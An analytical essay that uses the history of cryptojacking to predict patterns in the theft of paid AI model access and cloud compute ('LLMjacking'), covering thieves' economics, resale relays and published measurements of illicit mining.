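# What the History of Cryptojacking Predicts About the Theft of AI Model Access and Computing Power

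## Cryptojacking, stolen model access and why they are compared

Cryptojacking is the mining of cryptocurrency on computers or cloud accounts without the owner's permission. The thief keeps the coins, and the owner pays for the electricity or cloud rental. Since 2024, thieves have similarly taken over people's paid access to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They run their own requests or sell the access to others, and the provider charges the owner. Security firms call this LLMjacking. Records of cryptojacking go back to about 2011, while those of stolen model access cover only about two and a half years. This difference is the main reason to ask whether the older crime is a guide to the newer one.

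### How mining pays a thief

A cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin records its payments in a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers. The network chooses who adds each new batch of payments, or block, through a guessing contest, which Tekiner, Acar and colleagues (2021) describe in *SoK*, a survey of the research on cryptojacking. A miner combines the block's contents with a trial number and puts both through a hash function, a formula whose output nobody can predict without running it. If the output misses a target set by the network, the miner changes the trial number and tries again. The first miner to hit the target collects newly created coins and the fees on the payments in the block. Because there is no shortcut, a miner's chance of winning is proportional to the number of guesses its hardware can make.

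Monero, the coin that matters most here, adds a block about every two minutes and pays at least 0.6 coins for each, or about 432 coins a day across the whole network. A miner with a fraction *f* of the network's guessing power can expect about 432 × *f* coins a day. A millionth of the power earns about 0.0004 coins a day, so a thief needs a great many machines or very powerful ones to earn much. An honest miner also has to pay for hardware and electricity, which on an ordinary office computer usually cost more than the mining earns, while a thief pays almost nothing.

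Cryptojackers' choice of coin depends on the hardware they hijack. Early Bitcoin miners used ordinary processors, but graphics processors and then chips built only for mining overtook them, so a hijacked laptop now has practically no chance of winning a Bitcoin block. Monero's developers chose hash functions that suit ordinary processors and give special-purpose chips little advantage. Monero also hides who paid whom, so investigators mostly can't trace payments between wallets as they can with Bitcoin. Tekiner and colleagues found mining scripts on 6,269 web domains and estimated, from the mining services the scripts used, that 91% mined Monero. Malware installed on the computer itself can also use the graphics processor, and Bitcoin remained more common there. In a second collection of 20,200 mining programs, antivirus firms had put the word "bitcoin" in their labels for 7,111, though Tekiner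 and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are a weak guide to what a program mined.

Cryptojacking began with malware. By 2011 criminals were infecting personal computers with Bitcoin miners, and in December 2013 German police arrested two people over a network of infected machines that, by the police's count, had mined at least $950,000 worth of coins. In 2017 a service called Coinhive began offering website owners a short script that mined Monero on visitors' processors while a page stayed open. Coinhive meant it as an alternative to advertising and kept a share of the proceeds. Attackers soon planted the script on sites they had broken into and in advertisements on YouTube. After Coinhive closed in March 2019, attackers turned increasingly to cloud servers, which had far more computing power and let them mine for longer than an open browser tab allows. Tesla was one of the companies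 whose poorly configured cloud accounts attackers used for mining.

In all three settings, the thief earns more the longer the miner runs, and so has a reason to avoid being noticed. Of the 6,269 website scripts, 1,384 used only about a tenth of the processor's capacity, little enough that many visitors would not have noticed.

### What a key or a credential opens

Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power and charge by use. A customer opens an account, starts machines when they are needed and gets the bill afterwards. Model access is sold the same way. Customers pay for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests, and the price is usually per token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. Text the model writes costs more than text the customer sends. A quota limits how many tokens an account can use per minute.

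Brucato (2024), in *LLMjacking*, worked out what this means for the owner of a hijacked account. On Amazon's cloud at the time, Anthropic's model Claude 2 cost $0.008 per thousand tokens sent in and $0.024 per thousand written, an average of $0.016 if the two are equal. The starting quota was 500,000 tokens a minute. A thief who used all of it around the clock in four of Amazon's regions would run up

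500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080 a day.

This is an upper limit for one old model at 2024 prices, not a measured loss. The limit does not depend on the owner's usual spending, so a small firm that normally spends a few dollars a month may be exposed to much the same bill as a heavy user. The bill also arrives after the use. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a software architect who opened a bill in April 2026 and found $25,000 of charges for requests the architect had never authorized.

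An application programming interface (API) lets one piece of software use another, and an API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request. The provider checks the key, answers the request and charges the key's owner. Anyone who has the key can use it, including a thief who finds it in a programmer's public code. Owners can limit the damage by restricting a key to certain models or capping its spending. By itself, a stolen model key usually gives the thief only answers from a model, but Auth0, a company that sells login software, points out that some keys also give access to custom models and internal prompts.

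A cloud credential is a login, token or key for a cloud account, and the permissions its owner attaches determine what the holder can do. A narrow credential might let the holder read only a single folder, while a broad one lets the holder rent machines, create more credentials and switch on services the owner has never used. In 2024 the big cloud providers kept their hosted models off until a customer asked for them, sometimes on a short form, and Brucato considered this a "speed bump" for attackers rather than a real barrier. Later break-ins support that view. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports several in which the thief activated model services that the victim had not. A company can therefore lose money to LLMjacking without having bought access to a model. *Resource Hijacking*, an entry on this abuse from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, advises customers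 to review which identities in an account have excessive permissions.

A thief can profit from stolen model access without touching the victim's data, and the same is true of mining. Tekiner and colleagues explain that antivirus tools look for harmful behaviour, so a miner can pass for an ordinary program that uses a lot of computing power. A stolen model key leaves no program to find, because the computing happens on the provider's machines. Thieves who hold a broad cloud credential often do search the victim's systems, though. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) lists searches of code stores, databases and access logs, mostly for more credentials.

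Some thieves use the access themselves. Anthropic (2026) describes a hacktivist, a politically motivated hacker, who attacked several victims using stolen API keys. Others sell the access, which requires a relay, a server between paying customers and the model provider. The customer gets a password that works only on the relay. The relay adds a key from its pool to each request, forwards the request to the provider and sends back the answer. The customer never sees the stolen key, and the operator can replace one that stops working. The provider sees only the key owner's account, which makes attribution, or establishing who was behind a request, difficult. Honest companies can use the same software to manage several paid accounts in one place. Google calls relays that run on stolen access "LLM Mixers". One relay that Sugue describes sold unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month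 and left a single victim with almost $1 million in costs.

### Four things a thief can take

News reports use the word LLMjacking for several kinds of theft, which differ in what the owner pays for and who can see what the thief is doing.

| What the thief takes | What the owner pays for | Who can see the thief's requests |
|---|---|---|
| A model API key | Tokens | The model provider |
| A whole cloud account | Tokens, machine time or both | The owner, if logging of prompts is on |
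| Rented graphics processors | Machine time | Normally only the thief |
| An exposed self-hosted model | Electricity or machine time, and slower service | The owner, if the server keeps logs |

Brucato's findings about Amazon's logs explain the second row. The standard activity log recorded that somebody had called a model but not the text of the request. The owner had to turn on a separate log to keep the text, and some thieves checked for that log before they used an account.

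Graphics processors do most of the computing for modern AI, and cloud companies rent them out. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that in April 2026 an attacker used an access token exposed on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, to start high-performance graphics machines at a victim's expense. In what appears to be the same break-in, according to SecurityBrief US, the attacker also enabled AI services and asked the cloud provider for a higher quota of graphics hardware. A thief with such machines can run open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on suitable hardware, without going through a model company. Google suspects a group with alleged links to China of running these models inside hijacked cloud accounts, where no model provider can monitor the prompts. This complicates compute governance, the attempt to oversee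 AI by controlling access to the computing power it needs, because the customer on record is the victim.

In the fourth kind of theft, an organization installs an open-weight model on its own server and leaves the server open to the internet, and strangers send it requests without needing a credential. Techzine reports that one campaign, which the security firm Pillar Security calls Operation Bizarre Bazaar, systematically searched for such servers and sold access to them. This is the closest of the four to the original cryptojacking, because the work runs on the victim's own hardware and the cost may never appear as a separate line on a bill.

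Persuading a company's customer-service chatbot to write code is a borderline case that seldom costs the company much. Theft of model weights, the files that make up a trained model, is a different crime and falls outside the comparison, because a thief who copies the weights keeps the model permanently, while a stolen key works only until its owner cancels it.

### Where the comparison came from and how to test it

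The word LLMjacking dates from May 2024, when Brucato's employer, the cloud-security company Sysdig, used it for an attack in which thieves tried stolen cloud credentials on ten AI services. In *LLMjacking*, also written for Sysdig, Morin (2026) explains that the name follows cryptojacking and proxyjacking (the sale of other people's internet connections) because the aim is similar, and writes that "LLMjacking is the new cryptomining". The comparison is apt, but Sysdig also had a commercial interest in making it, since it sells tools that detect cryptojacking and LLMjacking and included a detection rule for its own product in the 2024 post.

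Others have accepted the comparison. MITRE's *Resource Hijacking*, part of a catalogue of attack methods that security teams use as a common vocabulary, covers both mining on other people's machines and the abuse of cloud services. In September 2024 MITRE added an entry that covers LLMjacking, and commented that such attacks abuse features of the system, so preventive controls cannot easily stop them. That seems too pessimistic if it means owners can do nothing in advance, since a spending cap is a preventive control that limits the loss even when the theft succeeds.

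As quoted by The Hacker News, Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) contrasts the "gradual resource consumption" of cryptojacking with charges from stolen model access that pile up within hours. The report draws on break-ins that Google's security subsidiary Mandiant investigated. In one case, a thief made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, or about 17 a second. The contrast holds for mining on one office computer. It is less clear when a thief uses a stolen cloud account to start hundreds of machines at once, because the account's quota limits usage there too.

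A second difference, which may matter more, is that answers from a model have no ready market. Anyone who mines a coin can sell it at the market price at any hour, but a thief with model access must either have a use for the answers or find and keep customers. Because miners never had customers, the history of cryptojacking is a poor guide to how the buyers of stolen access will behave.

The analogy is useful only if it yields predictions that could fail. If stolen model access resembles stolen processing power, thieves should move to whichever kind of access is easiest to turn into money, as miners moved to Monero. Owners should tend to notice the theft late. Measures that reduced illicit mining should have counterparts that reduce the theft of model access.

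No single kind of evidence can test all of this. Measurements of malware and websites give fairly good counts of miners, because mining code has to run on a victim's machine or in a visitor's browser, where scanners can find it. The same measurements cannot detect a stolen key. Incident reports give dates and bills for both crimes, but only for victims who noticed, and Mandiant's cases probably overrepresent large losses at firms that can afford investigators. Studies of the resale market record what buyers pay and which models are on offer, but a low price does not prove that the access was stolen. Researchers can use a honeypot, a decoy set up to attract attackers, to time how fast thieves find an exposed key or server. The detection lag, the time between the first unauthorized use and its discovery, is harder to measure this way, because researchers are watching the decoy and ordinary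 owners are not.

The best way to judge whether a defence works is to compare the amount of theft before and after it was introduced, which requires a defence with a clear starting date. Court records name the few offenders whom the police caught and sometimes state their takings. They also show whose identity was on the account, so they can be used to test know-your-customer checks, the rules that make a provider verify who its customers are. The best evidence of what thieves ask the models to do comes from the model companies' own misuse investigations. However, each company can see only the traffic on its own models, so it sees no traffic from a thief who runs an open-weight model on stolen graphics processors.

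## Economic reasoning: what a thief earns by mining, reselling or using stolen compute

A thief who takes over somebody else's computing power can mine with it, sell it or use it. Which of these the thief chooses, and whether the theft is worth the trouble at all, depends on a short sum that has the same form for cryptojacking and for stolen model access. The thief's gain is

*v* × *h* − *a* − *r*

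where *v* is the money that an hour of access brings in, *h* is the number of hours the access lasts, *a* is the cost of getting in, and *r* is the expected cost of punishment (the chance of a conviction times the cost of the penalty). The owner's loss is

*b* × *h*

where *b* is the hourly charge that the thief runs up.

The cost ratio, the victim's bill divided by the thief's revenue, is (*b* × *h*) / (*v* × *h*), or *b* / *v*. The hours cancel out, so an owner who cuts the thief off sooner saves money without changing the ratio. An early cut-off can still make the crime unprofitable, because the thief needs (*a* + *r*) / *v* hours to earn back *a* and *r*. In an invented example, a thief who does not fear arrest and spends $100 getting into an account that brings in $5 an hour breaks even after 20 hours. If the owner cuts off access after 10 hours, the thief loses $50.

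The ratio should normally be above one. If a rented machine mined coins worth more than its rent, people would rent more machines to mine. Because the network pays out a fixed number of coins a day, each miner's share would then shrink until the profit was gone. Similarly, few people will pay a reseller more than the official price for a model they could buy from its developer. The exceptions are buyers whom the developer won't serve and buyers who don't want the developer to know who they are.

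Theft can push *b* far above the owner's usual level. TechSpot's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes developers in Mexico who normally spent about $180 a month, or 25 cents an hour. After a thief got their key, they were charged $82,000 in 48 hours, about $1,700 an hour. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, many providers set no limit on an account's tokens, to avoid interrupting customers' work. As long as the owner pays, the provider also has less reason than the owner to cut off access quickly. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* reports that a Google representative responded that customers are responsible for securing their own credentials.

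### What mining paid TeamTNT

The best-known estimate of cryptojacking's cost, $53 to the victim for every $1 the thief earns, comes from a study of one group, TeamTNT (Sysdig, 2022). TeamTNT, which was probably a single person despite the name, had mined Monero on other people's servers since late 2019. It boasted about its break-ins on Twitter, which made it unusually easy to study.

Sysdig's researchers collected TeamTNT's mining programs from their own honeypots and from public malware collections, and looked in them for wallets, the addresses that receive the coins. One wallet sometimes led to an unknown program that contained more wallets, as Lang (2022) explains in *The Real Cost of Cryptomining*. The payments they could trace came to 39 coins. At the price of about April 2022, roughly $208 a coin, these were worth $8,120. For the victims' side, the researchers ran experiments on Amazon's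 cloud with many kinds of machine and arrived at a median cost of about $11,000 to mine one coin. Then they multiplied:

39 × $11,000 = $429,000, and $429,000 / $8,120 ≈ 53.

This calculation did not use any victim's actual bill, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Crypto-Thieves Cost Victims 53 Times What They Make* presented the result as extra charges that victims had incurred. Sysdig thinks it missed some wallets, but including them would not change the ratio, because each extra coin TeamTNT mined adds $208 to its revenue and $11,000 to the estimated cost. The ratio depends on the price of the coin and the price of cloud computing. With the coin at $54 and the same cloud cost, it would be about 204.

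A more serious doubt is that Sysdig's $11,000 is the full cost of renting a machine for as long as it takes to mine a coin, whereas TeamTNT mostly broke into servers that their owners were already renting. If the rent is a flat hourly rate, a miner adds little or nothing to the bill, and the owner loses mainly through slower service. If the price depends on use, the bill rises. For *A Floating Battleground*, Fuentes, Hilt and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro ran a miner on one of their own cloud machines and estimated that this would raise its cost from about $20 to $130 a month. The website on the same machine also became sluggish or unusable. The ratio of 53 therefore fits best when a thief uses stolen credentials to start new machines, and is probably too high for TeamTNT's usual victims. In the US prosecution of Charles Parks, who mined on cloud machines without paying for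 them, the ratio was only about 3.5.

Even if 53 is too high, it shows how little mining earns per machine. At that ratio, a machine that rents for $1 an hour earns the thief less than two cents an hour, and a thief who wants $1,000 a month needs about 74 such machines running nonstop. By some accounts, TeamTNT broke into more than 10,000 devices in a single campaign. If the traced coins had been its whole income, each device would have brought in less than a dollar. Mining at this rate makes sense only when *a* and *r* are close to zero, and for TeamTNT they probably were. The group found its victims automatically, and Sysdig considers mining much less risky than ransomware, which locks a victim's files for money and attracts the police.

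Other crimes also cost victims far more than they earn the criminals. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, about 100 times the roughly $200 million that spammers and the merchants they advertise take in worldwide. An earlier version of the paper described this as three times the ratio for car theft, which puts car theft at about 33. The comparison with TeamTNT is loose because much of a cloud bill is income for the cloud company. Society loses less than the victim does, since it loses only the electricity, the wear on the machines and the work they could have done instead.

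### What stolen model access brings in

With model access, *v* depends on what customers will pay. Jet Night, the relay from Google's investigations, sold unlimited use for about $60 a month. It cost one victim almost $1 million, and it would have needed about 16,700 monthly subscriptions to take in that much ($1,000,000 / $60). Its number of customers is unknown, but 1,000 subscribers for one month would have brought in $60,000, for a cost ratio of about 17. Since a relay usually draws on a pool of keys, the same subscribers may also have run up bills for other victims, which would raise the ratio.

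Flat pricing explains much of the waste. Subscribers who pay nothing for an extra request will send requests they would never buy at the official price, and an operator who doesn't pay for the tokens has little reason to stop them. At the 2024 prices in Brucato's calculation, $60 bought 3.75 million tokens, which a single account using its full quota of 500,000 tokens a minute would use up in seven and a half minutes. Some resellers charge for use instead, by selling credits. If such a reseller charges a tenth of the official price, the ratio of official price to revenue is 10, however much its customers use.

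The operator doesn't keep all of the revenue either. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Google as describing a "division of labor" between those who break in and those who run the relays. If they are separate businesses, the relay operator has to buy its stolen keys, and the price of a key becomes part of its *a*.

A thief who uses the access personally earns no revenue, so the cost ratio is meaningless. For this thief, *v* is the money saved by not paying the provider, plus the value of staying hidden. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* points out that commercial providers close accounts linked to malicious activity and that a payment method leaves a trail for investigators. Stolen access may therefore be worth more to criminals than the official price. If so, stricter identity checks would make it more valuable to people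 who can't pass them, but not to those who only want a lower price.

### Six predictions

The formula and the history of cryptojacking together suggest six predictions about stolen model access.

1. Theft moves to whatever is easiest to sell. A thief with a broad cloud credential can mine, start graphics machines or switch on AI services, and should choose the use that pays most for the least trouble. Fuentes and colleagues describe criminals who break into servers in order to sell the access and who mine on them only while waiting for a buyer. Google expects criminals to put LLMjacking ahead of cryptojacking, according to Muncaster. The prediction fails if thieves who could switch on AI services mostly go on mining.

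2. The volume of theft follows the price of the output. A higher *v* shortens the time needed to break even, so more break-ins become worth the effort. Huang and colleagues (2014) published the first large study of Bitcoin mining on infected computers, *Botcoin*, at a time when the coin's price had risen sharply. In UC San Diego's announcement, their co-author Alex Snoeren said that if mining ever became very profitable, "it could reinvigorate the malware industry". Monero later gave some support to this. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil counted mining programs by the year in which they were first seen, for *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (2019). Those that mined Monero went from about 1,600 in 2015 to 31,000 in 2017, when the price soared, and then fell to 6,200 in 2018, though another 14,000 had no date. Stolen model access should likewise grow when the models that people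 want are expensive or hard to get, and shrink when they are cheap.

3. Victims lose far more than thieves gain. The ratio should be well above one for model access, but there is no reason to expect 53 in particular. It depends on the reseller's discount and on whether customers pay a flat fee.

4. Thieves automate the abuse, and owners often discover it through the bill. Small earnings per victim force a thief to find victims by the thousand. Google describes one group that collected companies' keys from public code and tested each by asking a model for a single token, which the victims' detection tools missed. Techzine reports 35,000 attack sessions against decoy AI servers in December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. Mining slows the victim's machine, which sometimes gives the miner away. A stolen key slows nothing unless the thief uses up the quota, so the bill should matter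 even more here. One developer, posting under *Google AI Studio API key compromised* on a Google forum, learned of $6,486.81 in charges after a call or message from the bank, despite having spent hours setting up budgets and alerts.

5. Closing one channel moves activity elsewhere. A defence that makes one use of stolen access less profitable leaves the thief with the same skills and often the same credentials. After Coinhive closed, many attackers turned to cloud servers. The move should be incomplete, though. The second-best use pays less than the best one, or the thief would have chosen it already, and for some thieves it will not cover *a* and *r*. Total theft should therefore fall somewhat after a good defence, even as some of it moves.

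6. A few operators take most of the revenue. Software that finds victims costs about as much to write for ten machines as for ten thousand, so the largest thieves have the lowest costs per victim. Among the Monero campaigns that Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil could follow, the top ten mined more than the other 2,225 combined, and 99% earned fewer than 100 coins. TeamTNT, for all its fame, would have been among the 99% on its traced income of 39 coins. A relay gains from size in another way, because a large pool of keys keeps customers connected when one key stops working. On the other hand, Unit 42 finds that many resellers run on the same few free software packages, which makes it cheap for newcomers to set up a relay and may keep the market less concentrated than mining was.

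### Where the analogy breaks down

The predictions assume that a stolen hour of computing is much the same in both crimes, but it differs in several ways. The most important, as already mentioned, is that a miner doesn't have to find customers, while someone who resells model access has to advertise, take payments and deal with complaints. Buyers also can't easily tell which model is answering them, and Unit 42 warns that resellers may send their requests to an inferior one. Suspicious buyers will pay less, which lowers *v*. A thief with one stolen key may struggle to sell it, though small miners could always sell their coins. This weakens the first prediction for individual thieves and strengthens the sixth, because anyone without customers of their own needs a relay.

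Miners also share a limited income. The Monero network pays out roughly 432 coins a day, worth about $90,000 at April 2022's price, and each new miner, honest or criminal, takes a share from the rest. Demand for model answers has no such limit, although competition between resellers can still push prices down. In some of Google's cases, a single victim's charges came to more than $100,000 in a day, but a victim's bill is much larger than the thief's revenue, so it can't be compared directly with miners' income.

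Another difference is that a model provider can read the requests. Most miners join a pool, a service that combines many machines' guesses and divides the reward. A pool's operator can see how many machines report to a wallet and may ban a wallet with suspiciously many, so some thieves routed their machines through their own server to hide the number. The operator learns nothing else useful, because every miner does the same calculation. A model provider can cancel a key whose new requests look nothing like the owner's or ask for help with a crime. This should shorten *h* for thieves with unusual or alarming requests. It helps less against a relay whose customers mostly want help with ordinary programming, especially when the victim is a software company whose own requests look similar.

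Stolen access has to compete with cheap legal access. Mining has no real equivalent, since a coin mined on stolen compute is worth as much as any other. Answers from last year's best model lose value once a cheaper model gives equally good ones, and customers can also use open-weight models or the free versions that many companies offer. Strong enough competition would end the trade in stolen access without any new defence, but there is little sign of that yet. Unit 42 attributes the rise of the resale market to the soaring cost of the newest models and to regional restrictions, and cheaper older models solve neither problem. Thieves are more likely to keep moving to the newest and most expensive models, whose use also costs victims the most.

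Finally, the formula leaves out harm to people other than the thief and the owner. Illicit mining wastes electricity and slows down services, but the calculation itself hurts nobody, whereas a thief with a capable model can use it to attack other people. Sugue reports that John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told reporters that locking down model access would protect others from "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks". The size of the bill is a poor guide to this harm, and an owner's spending cap would stop a relay long before it stopped an attacker. A relay may run up $1 million in charges for customers who mostly want cheap help with their code, while an attacker may do serious damage with a few dollars' worth of tokens.

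## Measurements of illicit mining: malware, websites and cloud accounts

Researchers have looked for miners in collections of malware, on websites and on hijacked cloud machines, but nobody has measured cryptojacking as a whole. The results can't be added together because some studies count coins, some count websites and some count break-ins. The malware studies come closest to showing what the thieves earned.

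### Following the payments

Monero hides payments between wallets, but a thief who mines through a pool loses part of that secrecy. The mining program has to send the pool a wallet address for payment, so the address appears either in the program or in the messages it sends. Many pools also let anyone look up an address and see how much they have paid to it. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil relied on both facts in *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*.

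The researchers started with about 4.5 million files that had circulated between 2007 and early 2019. Most came from VirusTotal, a Google service that checks suspicious files with many antivirus programs, and from Palo Alto Networks. A file generally counted as malware if at least ten antivirus products flagged it, and as a miner if it showed signs of mining, such as contact with a known pool. Criminals often install legitimate mining programs unaltered, so the researchers kept a list of these programs to avoid counting them as malware. They ended up with 1,017,110 miners and 212,923 helper files, such as programs that download a miner. The "1.2 million malicious miners" in the study's summary is the total for both groups.

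The researchers then looked for wallets by searching inside the files and observing the files' behavior in a sandbox, a sealed-off test computer. In 103,894 files they found 16,050 wallet addresses, email addresses and other names by which pools identified the thieves. Because one thief may use several wallets and hundreds of files, they grouped files into campaigns when, for example, the files sent earnings to the same wallet, came from the same parent program or reached a pool through the same proxy. This produced 11,387 campaigns, about a fifth of which mined Monero.

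Finally, between July 2018 and April 2019, they repeatedly queried the main pools for payments to each wallet. They found that 2,235 Monero campaigns had received about 741,000 coins, worth about $58 million and equal to 4.37% of the Monero in circulation.

The coin total is more reliable than the dollar total, because the dollar values assume that the thieves sold on the day they were paid, and nobody knows when they sold. One campaign received 32,886 coins at an average price of about $1.60, worth $53,000 in total, while another received 22,520 coins at higher prices, worth about $5 million. If the first campaign had held its coins until May 2018, when the price was about $225, the coins would have sold for $7.4 million. For payments without a date, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil used an average price of $54.

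The true number of coins is probably higher than 741,000. The malware contained 4,980 email addresses used to mine at minergate, a pool that publishes no payments, and the study mostly leaves out malware that fewer than ten antivirus products recognized. The figure could be too high if criminals also used the same wallets for honest mining at home. The researchers could not separate those coins, but they think this is unlikely.

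The number of files is a poor guide to the number of victims. One campaign earned 23,300 coins with six known files, while another had about 12,000 files and did not make the top ten. For Freebuf, the largest campaign, a pool operator told the researchers that 5,352 internet addresses had mined for one of its wallets and 8,099 for another. The two wallets had earned 1,646 coins in total. If no address mined for both, that is about 0.12 coins per address, or less than $7 at $54 a coin. Addresses are only a rough count of machines, since a home connection can change its address and a whole office may share one. Still, the figure is consistent with each victim earning a thief very little.

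Bitcoin's fully public payments should make illicit mining income easier to add up, but estimates still differ. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil give two totals for the Bitcoin malware that Huang and colleagues studied in *Botcoin*. One is at least 4,500 coins, worth about $3.2 million in 2014, and the other is 14,979. The gap probably depends on how sure researchers must be that a wallet belonged to a criminal before they count it.

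### Mining scripts on websites

Researchers can find a mining script by visiting the website that runs it, but they have to tell it apart from other scripts that keep a processor busy. In *Web-based Cryptojacking in the Wild*, Musch, Wressnegger and colleagues (2018) checked the front pages of the million most popular sites in three passes.

In the first pass, an automated Chrome browser loaded each page and measured for five seconds how much processor time its scripts used. On an average site, the busiest function used 0.2% of the processor. The researchers flagged 4,627 sites that had a function using more than 5%, or that used programming techniques typical of miners. In the second pass, they watched each flagged site for 30 seconds without touching the page. An ordinary page uses little processor time once it has loaded, so they counted any function that kept using at least 10% of the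 processor as a miner. This left 1,939 sites. In the third pass, they searched the data from the first pass for code that matched these confirmed miners and found 567 more sites. On some of these, the miner was broken, switched off or waiting for the visitor to click. The total was 2,506, or one site in 400.

Musch and colleagues counted every miner that started without asking the visitor first, whether the site's owner or an intruder had installed it, so their total is not a count of hacked websites. Other researchers used different criteria. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil compared five crawls from 2018, led by Rüth, Konoth, Musch, Hong and Papadopoulos, and found that the share of sites with a miner varied more than a hundredfold.

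| Crawl | Sites checked | Sites with a miner | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rüth and colleagues | 10 million | 2,287 | 0.02% |
| Konoth and colleagues | 991,513 | 1,735 | 0.17% |
| Musch and colleagues | 1 million | 2,506 | 0.25% |
| Hong and colleagues | 548,624 | 2,770 | 0.50% |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | 3 million | 107,500 | 3.6% |

The highest and lowest figures come from studies of web mining in general, including mining as an alternative to advertising, while the three in between come from studies of mining without consent. Konoth's team and Musch's team used the same ranking of popular sites and got fairly similar results. A reasonable reading is that in 2018 between one and five in every thousand popular websites mined on their visitors' computers without asking.

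Crawls miss some of the mining that visitors encountered. Musch and colleagues looked only at front pages, so they would not have found a miner on a video page one click away. A crawler also can't find a script that isn't on the website. Attackers had exploited a flaw in more than 200,000 MikroTik routers to insert a mining script into the web traffic passing through them. People connecting through those routers could get a miner from a site that was clean for everyone else.

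### Why a website earned so little

Website studies mostly estimate income from the number of visitors. On an average site with an active miner, visitors spent a combined 1,550 hours a day. Musch and colleagues assumed that each visitor's computer made 80 guesses a second, and Coinhive, the most popular mining service, paid 0.00005749 coins per million guesses:

1,550 hours × 3,600 seconds × 80 guesses ≈ 446 million guesses a day,

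446 × 0.00005749 ≈ 0.026 coins, or about $5.80 at $225 a coin.

The most profitable site, which streamed films to 1.3 million visitors a day, would have earned only about $340 because the average visitor stayed about three minutes. Coinhive also kept 30% of the proceeds.

Even $5.80 may be too high. In the researchers' tests, computers made between 35 and 149 guesses a second and phones between 12 and 35. The calculation also ignores the limits that many sites put on their miners to avoid annoying visitors, most commonly 50–70% of the processor. But when the researchers set popular miners to use 1% of the processor, the actual load never fell below about 20%. If the survey by Tekiner and colleagues took its figures from the scripts' settings, its low-power scripts may have been easier to notice than those figures suggest.

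Advertising would usually have paid better than mining. Musch and colleagues calculated that Pornhub, with 81 million daily visitors staying about ten minutes each, could have earned about $50,000 a day from mining. At a typical rate of $1 per thousand views, one advertisement per visitor would have earned $81,000 a day. Mining made sense mainly for sites that advertisers paid badly or avoided, and for intruders who had no other way to make money from another site's visitors.

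At $5.80 a day each, the 1,939 active sites would have earned about $11,000 a day, or roughly 1,500 Monero coins a month. Konoth's team estimated about 750 a month for its 1,735 sites. Malware brought in an average of 13,700 coins a month over four and a half years. The comparison is loose, because that average includes early years when Monero was cheap and had few competing miners, but malware was clearly the bigger business. It could run on a machine for months, while a website could mine only during a visit of a few minutes. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil consider the website estimates unreliable because they rest on guesses about visitors, the length of visits and the devices people use.

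### What Google counted in its cloud

Google has published reports on attacks on cloud customers since 2021. Its figures on mining, 86% in 2021 and 65% in 2022, do not establish a trend because Google changed what it was counting.

Google's *Threat Horizons* (2021) covered 50 rented machines on Google's cloud that attackers had recently taken over. Attackers mined on 43 of them, or 86%. They used five to scan the internet for other targets and four to attack other computers, and some machines served several purposes. Attackers got in through a weak or missing password in nearly half of the cases, and through leaked credentials, such as keys in public code, in only 4%.

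With only 50 machines in the sample, the true share used for mining could have been anywhere from about 74% to 93%, even if Google had picked them at random. Google does not explain how it chose them, and the choice may well have favoured miners. A mining program keeps the processor busy, and in most of the timed cases it arrived within 22 seconds of the break-in, so it is easier to notice than an intruder who copies files.

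The 65% in Google Cloud's *September 2022 Threat Horizons Report* (2022) is a share of incidents, not of machines or accounts, in the second quarter of that year, and the report does not give the number of incidents. One incident can involve many machines, and a miner benefits from starting as many as possible, so the share of incidents could be lower than the share of machines even if attackers had not changed their behaviour. Google Cloud also concluded that attackers who mine often expect owners to find them quickly, and rely on the number of break-ins rather than on how long each one lasts. In the thief's sum, they accept a small *h* for each victim and make up for it by keeping *a* close to zero.

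In the first half of 2024, mining made up about 60% of what attackers did after getting in, according to Enzoic's *Google Threat Horizon Analysis*, a security company's summary of Google's findings. Attempts to move on to other systems came second at about 24%. Mining was thus still the most common use of a hijacked Google Cloud account when the first reports of LLMjacking appeared. The three figures are consistent with a slow decline, but changes in what Google counted could also explain the drop.

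In the second half of 2024, Google Cloud extended its research to risks that organizations had neglected, according to a later edition of its *Threat Horizons* report. The *Cloud Threat Horizons H2 2025 Report* (2025) breaks incidents down by how attackers got in. Weak or missing credentials accounted for 47.1% and poor configuration for 29.4%. By the second half of 2025, according to the *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026), credentials had fallen to 27.2%, while flaws in customers' own software had risen from 2.9% to 44.5%. These figures do not show what the attackers wanted.

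The 2026 edition does have figures on attackers' aims, but they come from Mandiant's investigations across all the major cloud platforms. Data theft was the most common aim, at 73%. "Resource co-opting", at 5%, could include mining, but the examples are of attackers who used victims' systems to host or send fraudulent messages. These figures don't show that mining fell from 86% to 5%, partly because a company is more likely to call in Mandiant over stolen customer data than over a miner on one server.

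Illicit mining has continued. In late 2025, Google Cloud saw several attackers install XMRig, a free mining program, within about 48 hours after a serious software flaw was announced. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil had already found the same program in 262 of the Monero campaigns they studied. The Google series is much less useful for measuring stolen model access, because a thief with a model key does not take over a machine.

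### Did mining follow the price?

If the volume of theft follows the price of its output, illicit mining should have grown as Monero's price rose in 2017 and shrunk as the price fell for most of 2018. The number of new Monero-mining files did rise in 2017 and fall in 2018. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil could not date some files, but even if all of those came from 2018, that year would still have had fewer new files than 2017.

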